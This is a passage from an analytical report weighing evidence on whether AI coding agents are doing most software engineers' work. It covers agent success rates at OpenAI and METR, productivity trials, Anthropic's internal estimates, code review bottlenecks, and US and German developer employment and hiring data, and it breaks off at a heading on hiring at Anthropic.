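OpenAI has tried to measure success on work that its employees needed done. Its "researchers" include people who build and run the software behind its experiments, so much of this work is engineering.

OpenAI described its first method in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded and how often someone had intervened. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. These may well have been the harder or vaguer ones, in which case the success rates were too high.

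Success rates generally rose between January and July, but agents still needed a lot of guidance. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, uses an updated method and compares March with October. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

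| Time a person would need | Completed without help, March | Completed without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In seven months, the success rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so the increase may not be purely a gain in ability.

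That effect could be large. If agents complete 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and researchers hand over equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 35%. If researchers learn to hand over four routine tasks for every difficult one, the rate rises to 50% with no improvement in the agents. Handing over more difficult tasks would have the opposite effect. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level work as the year went on, which would have held the success rate down. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents did.

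Success also varied with the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. This coding work is closer to what most software engineers do, though it's unusually demanding because small inefficiencies cost a great deal at OpenAI's scale. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, writes that agents failed 75% of the coding tasks, but some of those tasks may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in.

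Applying METR's curve to OpenAI's figures gives a rough comparison. If each band is treated as a task of roughly middle length (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the 50% time horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, close to METR's trend. But the October horizon is far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for a model from the spring. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

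Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a harsher conclusion by comparing horizons at 80% success. At that success rate, estimates that extend METR's trend to newer models are 33 times as long as the horizon Naam derives from OpenAI's data, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts implied. The rough curve also shows slow growth, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, but these figures are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than any in the table.

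The two kinds of test define success differently, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Nobody can interrupt an agent in METR's test, but at OpenAI a researcher may step in to save ten minutes, and the task then counts as an assisted success even if the agent would have finished it alone. Real tasks also depend on knowledge that METR deliberately designs its tasks not to require, such as why a team abandoned an earlier approach.

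Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six models on its own staff's work, which is mostly research and data analysis. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

OpenAI's researchers still find the agents valuable. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. When researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the best agents, their median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power.

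### What the rates mean for "most, maybe all"

Errors compound across the stages of a job just as they do across the sessions of a project. To fix the bank's double payments, an agent has to find the cause, choose a remedy, write and test the change, release it, and watch for trouble afterwards. If it gets each of these five stages right 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of getting the whole job right is:

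0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

| Success at each stage | Success at all five |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% |

An agent that looks excellent at every stage can therefore fail at two jobs in five.

The calculation is too pessimistic if agents notice their own mistakes, as they often do when a test fails. An agent that catches and repairs half of its errors goes from 90% to 95% at each stage, and from 59% to 77% overall. The calculation is also too pessimistic if the failures are concentrated in a few jobs, in which case the overall rate could be close to 90%. The weakest stage matters more than the average, though. If an agent writes serving code successfully 25% of the time and monitors systems successfully 79% of the time, it will do both in a row about 20% of the time.

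AI can do most of the work even when its rate of unaided success is low, because a failed attempt may need only a little help. For example, agents might finish alone 46 of 100 delegated tasks that would each have taken a person three hours. If an engineer can finish each of the other 54 in half an hour, people spend 27 hours on work that used to take 300, and AI has done 91% of it. That would satisfy even the third of Amodei's five steps. Ten minutes of checking on each of the 100 tasks adds nearly 17 hours and lowers AI's share to 85%. If the engineer needs two hours for each failed task instead, with the same checking, AI's share is 58%.

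For tasks that engineers choose to delegate, OpenAI's figures are compatible with AI doing "most" of the work in the everyday sense, and perhaps nearly 90% of it. The share depends on how long engineers take to rescue failed attempts, which the success rates don't measure.

They also leave out the tasks that engineers kept for themselves. If OpenAI's researchers handed over 70% of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would have completed only 32% of all such tasks alone. The 70% is hypothetical, but the true share is certainly below 100%, and people tend to keep the work they expect an agent to get wrong. These results are far from the "maybe all" in Amodei's forecast, which would require agents to succeed alone at nearly every task, including those that nobody yet trusts them with.

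### What the tests leave out

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* first criticizes METR's tasks as unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. METR describes them as much "cleaner" than real work, most of which involves other people and results that software can't score. In METR's research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance was substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests did.

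The times also come from people new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who has worked on the same code for years has knowledge the newcomer lacks and might need only half an hour. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced engineer does in a day.

None of these tests covers long-term maintenance. FrontierCode stops at the decision to merge, long before the design faults that worry Nedelcu would show. To find them, a test would need to have an agent maintain a program for a year or more while customers, security rules and neighbouring systems change, and by then several newer models would have replaced the one being tested.

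Unclear requirements are hard to test for a different reason. Whoever writes a benchmark has to know what counts as a right answer, so somebody settles the ambiguities before the model starts. At the bank, one manager may want the duplicate payments hidden from the app immediately, while another wants them left visible until the accounts department finishes investigating. An engineer has to discover the disagreement, then get the managers to agree or find someone who can overrule one of them. A benchmark can include a vague request, but it's much harder to simulate two managers who change their minds after seeing the first version.

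The controlled tests exclude live failures because nobody wants to disrupt a real bank to evaluate a model. A simulated failure can test whether an agent finds the cause, but not whether it correctly judges how much risk the bank will accept during a real one.

OpenAI's records come closest to covering them, since its agents monitor real training runs and troubleshoot real systems. Several teams that held regular sessions to help researchers with broken experiments told the company that attendance had fallen during 2026, and one team had stopped holding them. Those failures happen inside the company, though, among colleagues who understand that experiments break, and they waste money without causing errors for customers, such as double charges.

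## Evidence on productivity

Tests of AI agents can't show how much AI has increased software teams' output, because engineers can work faster with AI even if no agent ever finishes a task alone. Engineers' own estimates aren't enough either, because people misjudge how much time AI saves them. METR showed this in a randomised trial in early 2025, using models that are now long out of date.

### The trial that found a slowdown

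*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which METR recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on open-source projects. They had been on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid developers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

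METR measured the effect like this:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they thought it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

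Field experiments before METR's study had found gains of 14% to 51%, but they counted lines of code, pull requests or commits (saved sets of changes). AI can raise all three without anyone getting more done, if it writes longer code for the same function or if people split one change into several. The developers in METR's study described each task before the coin toss, so longer code couldn't make them look faster.

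These developers were also unusually hard for AI to help. They knew their projects thoroughly, their reviewers had high standards, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result didn't mean AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models wouldn't help in the same projects. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they could believe AI had been a hindrance a few months earlier but found it "much much harder to believe now".

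Patel raised this study with Amodei in February 2026, but he said it found that developers merged less work, whereas METR had measured time. Amodei replied that Anthropic worried about competitors using its models, which would make no sense if the models secretly slowed people down. That is a fair argument against a slowdown at Anthropic, but it doesn't show how large the gain was.

### Developers who won't work without AI

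METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In February it published results from more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

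METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20.

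Suppose that developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the long task out of the experiment, METR measures 18 hours with or without AI and concludes that AI saves no time. The participant who wrote about the first trial had also kept important or daunting tasks out of it, so the 19% slowdown may be overstated for the same reason.

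Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, interpreted METR as saying that controlled measurement is now nearly impossible. METR was less pessimistic and listed several other study designs it might try.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which every participant had eight hours of their own time to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

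Nobody had to give up AI, which avoids the recruitment problem, but the comparison shows only how much more the newer model helps than the older one. The task also suits AI well because the script's running time gives an immediate score, which few of an engineer's tasks have. In a similar test at Anthropic, Claude working alone made some training code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

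### Three figures for one company

Anthropic's own figures from the first half of 2026 are very far apart.

| Period | What the figure compares | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The company's pace with and without coding models, as estimated by Amodei | 1.15 to 1.2 times |
| March 2026 | Research staff's output with Claude Mythos Preview and with no AI, by their own median estimate | About 4 times |
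| April to June 2026 | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times |

Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The company also says it doesn't reward employees for writing more lines. That removes one reason to pad the code, but an agent may still write more code than a person would for the same task.

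The fourfold figure comes from a poll that asked 130 people about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower, partly because METR has shown that developers can overestimate such gains.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, mostly outside the AI companies, about the speed and value of their work with AI separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten works ten times as fast, but adds little value if the chart hardly matters to the project. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys count work like this, which would inflate their estimates.

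Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. The sample was also far from random, since about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, including that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse.

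All three of Anthropic's figures could still be roughly right, because producing more code doesn't increase everything else that research needs. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out what eight times as much code would imply for a researcher's total output. If the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, the answer is more than double. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. A standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, gives a result of that size:

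total output = (code)^a × (other work)^(1 − a)

Here a is the share of working time spent on code before AI. If a was 0.5, and people do no more of the other work than before, total output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

If Claude needs twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing, engineers who merge eight times as many lines produce only four times as much working software, which may be what some of the staff meant by "four times". If half of that software is of little use, the amount of useful code has only doubled, and each person's total output rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or 41%. AI progress also depends on computing power, which coding agents don't supply. If people and computing power count equally, the company's pace rises by a factor of 1.41^0.5, or 19%, which is within Amodei's range. These assumptions are hypothetical and were chosen to make the figures agree, but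 none is extreme.

The figures also come from different months, and the models were improving quickly. By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. About a month later, Anthropic put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more in its report on Claude Opus 5.5, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

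These later estimates are more comparable to Amodei's 15–20% than the counts of code are. If they are roughly right, AI's effect on Anthropic's overall pace grew several-fold between February and the autumn. Outsiders have had to rely mostly on the company's data to judge this. Lorica notes that METR thought other factors had probably mattered more than AI in late 2025.

### More code and more incidents elsewhere

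The best data from other companies comes from telemetry, the records that software tools keep automatically as people work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes results from a survey and from telemetry. In the 2025 survey by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, most respondents felt that AI had made them more productive. Telemetry from Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, showed a steep rise in the time spent reviewing pull requests.

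By May 2026, Faros AI was tracking 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still producing more than before, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than their output. An incident is a failure in live software, such as a bank's double payments.

Bugs per developer can rise without the code getting worse, because a developer who ships twice as many changes of the same quality will also ship twice as many bugs. A rise in incidents per pull request is more worrying, because that measure already accounts for the number of changes. It means changes have become riskier if the typical pull request hasn't grown much, but if pull requests have doubled in size, some of the increase may only reflect the extra code in each one.

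Telemetry has no control group, so AI may not have caused all of this. A company that adopts AI may also be hurrying to release products or cutting the staff who test them. But the pattern fits the GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, in which coding agents led to eight times as many lines of code and only 30% more releases. The eightfold rise is the same as Anthropic's, and the 30% increase is much closer to the modest gains in the trials.

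Some problems also appear too late for a trial to measure. The Next Web reports that AI-written code ships faster, but bugs appear later and maintenance work accumulates. METR's 2025 trial counted the time developers spent on changes that reviewers asked for, but not time spent on repairs after a task was finished. A quick fix that caused a week of repairs six months later would still count as time saved. The researchers The Next Web cites advise companies to treat AI's output like a junior developer's and review all of it, which keeps quality up but uses some of the time AI saved.

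### How review becomes the bottleneck

Human review can become a bottleneck, as it has at Anthropic. Suppose a hypothetical team writes 16 changes a week. Each takes two hours to review, and the two senior engineers who review them have 40 hours a week between them, enough for 20 changes. When the team adopts coding agents and starts writing 48 changes a week, the reviewers still get through 20, so the queue grows by 28 every week. After four weeks, 112 changes are waiting, which is more than five weeks of review work. The team writes three times as many changes as before but releases only 25% more.

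The reviewers could stop the queue growing by spending 50 minutes on each change instead of two hours, but they would miss more mistakes, and each mistake that reaches customers takes engineers away from other work. It would work better for the engineers who used to write code to help with reviewing, provided they understand the code well enough. Understanding it is difficult because the author of a change used to be able to explain it, and now there may be nobody who has thought it through.

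Testing also gets harder as the number of changes grows, because two changes can each pass their tests and still break something when a team combines them. Sixteen changes form 120 possible pairs and 48 form 1,128, so tripling the number of changes creates more than nine times as many possible clashes. Most pairs are unrelated, and automatic tests catch many of the clashes, but a person or an agent still has to work out which change to alter.

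AI can also do some of the reviewing. In Anthropic's retrospective test, its automated reviewer caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that had later caused failures. If a company merges three times as many changes, each as risky as before, and the reviewer stops a third of the bugs that used to get through, the company will still have twice as many incidents. To keep incidents at their old level, the reviewer would have to stop two-thirds of those bugs, or seven-eighths if the company merged eight times as many changes.

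The calculation assumes that people keep reviewing as carefully as they did. In that case, the automated reviewer makes the software safer but does little to shorten the queue. It saves senior engineers time only if they let it replace some of their own checks, and then it must also catch the problems those checks would have caught. Anthropic's models have improved since it published the result in June, so newer ones may be able to do this.

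The same increase in work affects systems that companies share. According to Anthropic, developers made about a billion commits on GitHub in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. That is about 14 times the 2025 weekly average, but it is not evidence that the output of useful software has grown 14-fold.

If automated review and testing become good enough, the bottleneck will move again, this time to choosing which projects to pursue. Anthropic says its employees already have far more new ideas, tools and projects than the company can take on. Its models are weakest at this part of the work.

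### What a faster engineer shows about the forecast

The gain in engineers' productivity limits how much of their old work AI can have taken over. By Amdahl's law, an engineer who doubles their output of the same kind of work has saved half the hours it used to take, and one who quadruples it has saved 75%. Saving 90%, the standard in the third of Amodei's five steps, would raise output tenfold.

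The March poll at Anthropic suits this calculation because it covered projects that people would have worked on anyway. Taken at face value, the median answer means AI was saving the company's research staff three-quarters of their time. That would be "most" of their work in the everyday sense, four months before the forecast window opened, though well short of 90%. The 1.4 to 2 times in METR's wider survey implies time savings of 29% to 50%. Both figures rest on people's impressions of their own work, which were badly wrong in 2025, and are now more than seven months old.

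A large productivity gain doesn't show that AI does any task end to end, either. Suppose an engineer has four tasks that each used to take ten hours. If AI did three of them completely and left the fourth to the engineer, the engineer would spend ten hours instead of 40 and be four times as productive. The gain would be the same if AI finished none of the tasks by itself but cut the engineer's time on each to two and a half hours of explaining, correcting and checking.

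## Evidence on jobs and hiring

Amodei's Davos forecast was that AI would do software engineers' work, and he said separately that job losses would lag behind what AI can do. Many people still took him to mean that engineers would lose their jobs by January 2027. With about six weeks left, that claim is plainly wrong for the occupation as a whole, but it is harder to tell whether AI has begun to keep young people out of the profession.

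### Developers' jobs in the United States

In July 2026, as the forecast window opened, 2.8% of Americans in technology occupations were unemployed, compared with 4.3% of all American workers. These figures come from CBINEWS (2026), a Chinese trade site reporting on CompTIA's analysis of official data. CompTIA sells training and certifications for technology workers. Employers had 46,082 job advertisements out for software developers, more than for any other technology occupation.

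An occupation can shrink without its unemployment rate rising, however. Employment in technology occupations fell by about 26,000 that July, yet the unemployment rate fell from 2.9%. CBINEWS took this to mean that people who lost jobs were finding new ones quickly, but the rate also falls when people leave the field. And because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, a graduate who has never worked as a developer doesn't count as an unemployed developer.

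Demand seems to have strengthened since then. CompTIA (2026) reported in October that employers' demand for technology workers had reached a three-year high. Its *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026), published on 4 December, says employers were still adding technology workers and hiring activity was well ahead of the previous year's. The wider economy was weaker. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, although unemployment fell to 4%.

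To cover a longer period, Pallás used official figures for computer systems design, an industry that employs many developers. The industry had 2.36 million workers in September 2026, about 5% fewer than at its peak in March 2023 but still more than before the pandemic. The count includes accountants and salespeople at these companies and leaves out developers who work for banks or shops, so it only roughly tracks developer jobs. Still, the decline is far smaller than the 90% fall in demand for engineers that is the last of Amodei's five steps.

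The number of job advertisements has changed much more than employment. The job site Indeed publishes an index of American software postings, set to 100 on 1 February 2020. The early figures below are calculated from Pallás's percentages. The later ones come from *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, and from Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm.

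| Date | Software postings |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2022, the peak | About 230 |
| 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT | About 140 |
| 27 February 2026, five weeks after Davos | 71.0 |
| 1 May 2026 | 72.1 |
| June 2026 | 72.5 |

Programming job postings hardly changed in the months after Amodei spoke, but they had already been recovering for a year. They rose almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, and the summer of 2026, while all American postings fell 7%. By 9 October 2026, programming postings were 28% higher than in May 2025, according to Pallás. They increased as coding agents improved, contrary to what the headlines about Davos suggested.

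The recovery has mostly helped experienced people. Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026.

*State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), a November report on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide, is less encouraging. Open engineering roles grew 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025 but only 2.5% in the past year, and there were fewer in November than in March. These findings and Indeed's can both be right, because Indeed counts advertisements from every kind of American employer, and CompTIA's December headline suggests that much of the growth is outside technology companies.

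According to Rachitsky's data, American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half of the 239,000 at the 2022 peak, and the number has fallen every year since that peak. From January 2024, openings rose 44% while hiring fell 17%. Rachitsky thinks companies are finding good engineers harder to recruit. Employers may also be advertising jobs they don't intend to fill. Pallás cites an estimate by Greenhouse, a recruiting software company, that 18% to 22% of postings on its platform were such "ghost jobs". These would explain the widening gap between openings and hiring only if they had become more common.

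### The boom that came before

Coding agents can't have caused most of the fall in software job postings. Pallás calculates that 53% of the drop from the peak happened before ChatGPT was released, and nearly all the rest happened before Claude Code was released.

Software job postings peaked during the pandemic at an abnormal 2.3 times their earlier level, as companies hired for a surge in online business that many expected to last. Indeed's Laura Ullrich attributed part of the later hiring slowdown to this overstaffing, according to CIO Dive. Comparing 2026 with early 2022 therefore makes the market look worse than comparing it with an ordinary year would.

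Interest rates then rose. The Federal Reserve began raising them on 16 March 2022, two weeks after postings peaked, and took its main rate from 0.08% to 5.33% in about a year and a half. Software is sensitive to this because companies pay engineers now for products that earn money later. Suppose a project costs $1 million today and will bring in $1.2 million in five years. Its value today is:

value today = $1.2 million / (1 + interest rate)^5

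At 0.08%, that is about $1.195 million, so the project is worth doing. At 5.33%, it is about $926,000, and the company loses money by going ahead. Real companies borrow at higher rates than these, but the effect is the same.

US tax law also changed in 2022. Companies had to spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it immediately, until Congress reversed the rule in July 2025. Pallás found no serious study of how much this affected hiring. The reversal may have helped hiring recover, and higher interest rates may have contributed to the earlier job losses, so it is harder to attribute either the losses or the recovery to AI.

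### Germany

German figures look worse than American ones. Richter (2026), in *IT-Arbeitsmarkt November 2026*, reports that 101,561 people were looking for work in IT that November, the most since 2012. The number of unemployed IT workers fell slightly, and vacancies were stable. The number of job-seekers can rise while unemployment falls because German statistics also count people who have registered for help finding work but still have a job, for example while they work out their notice.

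Indeed Hiring Lab also found that software's share of all job postings was rising in most of the large, developed economies it examined, but not in France or Germany. It rose most consistently in English-speaking countries, where Indeed thinks companies and workers may have adopted coding agents earlier. If agents were already replacing engineers on a large scale, those countries should have been the first to show a decline. The share was still declining in Germany, but that may have more to do with the German economy than with AI.

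### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is affecting jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for companies employing more than 26 million Americans. The study follows full-time workers at a fixed set of companies from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million people in any month.

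The researchers measured each occupation's exposure to AI with ratings published in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 had rated tasks from a government database of occupations by how susceptible they were to automation by a language model. The researchers combined these ratings into a score for each occupation and sorted the occupations into five groups, with software developers in the most exposed group. Because the score describes what AI might be able to do, not how much employers use it, they also checked their results against records of how people used Claude.

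Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose about 10%. The headline figure compares the two:

gap = 1 − (0.89 / 1.10) = 0.19

Employment of young people in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest, though it has not necessarily fallen by 19%. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

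The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the results every month, has a separate chart for software developers. In October 2026 it showed large declines in employment for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest group and growth for older developers. According to Stanford's AI Index, an annual report that Pallás cites, employment of the youngest developers has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024.

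The 19% gap is a severe loss for young workers, but it isn't mainly due to programmers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed all computer occupations from the data, the estimate hardly changed. Accounting for interest rates or remote work didn't make much difference either, but accounting for education did. Young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed, but only 9 points behind once the researchers accounted for the share of workers with degrees. They can't say which figure is better, because AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, or something else may have hurt young graduates.

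Part of the decline also reverses an earlier rise. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose 13 points from its pre-pandemic level by mid-2020 and has since fallen 30. *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes the findings as patterns rather than estimates of what AI caused.

The timing of the decline is another reason for caution. Similar studies in the United States and Britain have found that hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI began to weaken in 2022, according to SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford. AI at that time could suggest a few lines of code but couldn't carry out an engineer's task from start to finish. The kind of AI that Amodei described at Davos therefore didn't start the decline, though coding agents may well have deepened it since.

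### Studies that find little effect

Other researchers have found weaker effects or none, often because they measured something different. Brookings says research on AI and the labour market is still in its "first inning".

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three studies of whole occupations that found no widespread fall in employment in exposed jobs, and they found none in their own data. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up about 7% of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall among the young workers in those groups removes less than half a percent of total employment, far too little to stand out in a study that combines all ages.

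National surveys cover a more representative set of employers than ADP's customers, but they include fewer young people in each occupation. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell 2.2 points behind the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. The margin of error ran from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point gain, so there may have been no gap. In ADP's payroll data, the gap over the same period was 13.2 points. Most of the difference between the two sources came from education, health care and public administration, so it would matter less for conclusions about developers.

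Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job postings instead of payroll data. They found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work, which may make companies less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to their own data and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They conclude that the results probably differ because of the data sets used.

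In March 2026, Anthropic found only a small, statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between workers in occupations exposed to AI and those in unexposed ones, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company's blog. According to the same blog, the International Monetary Fund reached the same conclusion in an analysis of Denmark. But Anthropic also found that workers aged 22 to 25 had become 14% less likely to find jobs in exposed occupations, a result it called only marginally significant. Both findings can be true if young people who can't get programming jobs take other work, because they wouldn't be counted as unemployed.

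### Why beginners would be affected first

The payroll data shows that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell because companies hired fewer of them. Departures, including job losses, declined.

Automation would probably reduce the hiring of beginners first. A company that lays people off pays severance, damages morale and loses people who know how its systems work, and it may have to rehire some of them if the AI doesn't work well enough. Leaving a vacancy unfilled is much less expensive and disruptive. Beginners also bring mostly what Brynjolfsson and colleagues call codified knowledge, the kind people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and AI models have been trained on such texts. Experienced engineers have more knowledge that nobody has written down.

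A small drop in the need for engineers can cause a large drop in junior hiring. For example, a company with 100 engineers might lose ten each year and replace them with graduates. If AI lets the company do the same work with 95 engineers, it hires five graduates instead of ten. Its engineering employment falls by 5% and its graduate hiring by 50%, without any layoffs.

Because of the same arithmetic, a fall in junior hiring is weak evidence of what caused it. If the company had decided to manage with 95 engineers because of higher interest rates, it would also have halved its graduate intake. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a general slowdown in hiring hits young people hardest. They think the slowdown is only part of the explanation, partly because they found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree.

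### Layoffs that companies blamed on AI

News stories linked three large layoffs in 2026 to AI. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare the official explanation for each with what else was happening at the company.

| Company | Jobs cut | The company's explanation | The competing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, February | 4,000 | AI allows "smaller and flatter teams" | Headcount had more than tripled in the pandemic, and the company was under financial pressure |
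| Snap, April | About 1,000 | Mainly AI, which wrote 65% of new code | An activist investor was demanding cost cuts |
| Intuit, May | More than 3,000 | Too many management layers and "coordination-heavy roles" | Press reports linked the cuts to its new deals with Anthropic and OpenAI |

Block's job cuts are the strongest case for AI as a cause, because its founder, Jack Dorsey, cited specific improvements in models in late 2025. Yet Naoko Takeda, a data scientist who turned down a 75% raise to stay, wrote that the company had pushed AI on everyone and that she saw "very limited gains in productivity". Hers is only one employee's view, but it is hard to see how AI could have replaced 4,000 people in a few months if the staff using it saw so little benefit.

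The pattern of job cuts at Snap, which has lost money in every full year since it listed its shares in 2017, doesn't suggest that AI caused them. About 150 of the jobs were in the augmented-reality division and covered many kinds of role. If AI coding had been the main reason, programmers across the company should have made up more of those cut.

The press attributed Intuit's layoffs to AI, but its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI". He had reason to deny it, since customers and remaining staff might dislike the idea, but many other executives had an incentive to blame AI. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was received better than financial trouble.

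Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing for a position, and a company's financial trouble doesn't rule out AI as a factor in its layoffs. A company that has to cut costs may cut more engineers than it otherwise would because it thinks AI can do their work. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large reductions in headcount in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had done so because of AI already in use. Forecasts like Amodei's may therefore have led some companies to lay people off before AI could do their work.

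### The box on New York's layoff notices

New York requires employers to notify the state before a mass layoff or site closure, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if AI or automation contributed. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the first full year ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had, in a notice covering 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off in the period, or about 0.2%.

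The true share is probably higher. Employers decide for themselves whether AI was a cause, and they gain nothing by reporting it to the state and may attract bad publicity. A chief executive can credit AI when talking to investors, who like efficiency, and still leave the box on the state's form empty. The form also allows only a yes or no answer about AI, although it may be one of several reasons for a layoff.

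More fundamentally, the notices cover only people who lose their jobs. If AI mainly reduces hiring, a company could halve its graduate intake every year without having to file one. The notices are good evidence against a wave of acknowledged AI layoffs in New York, but they can't show the change that the payroll data suggests.

### Hiring at Anthropic

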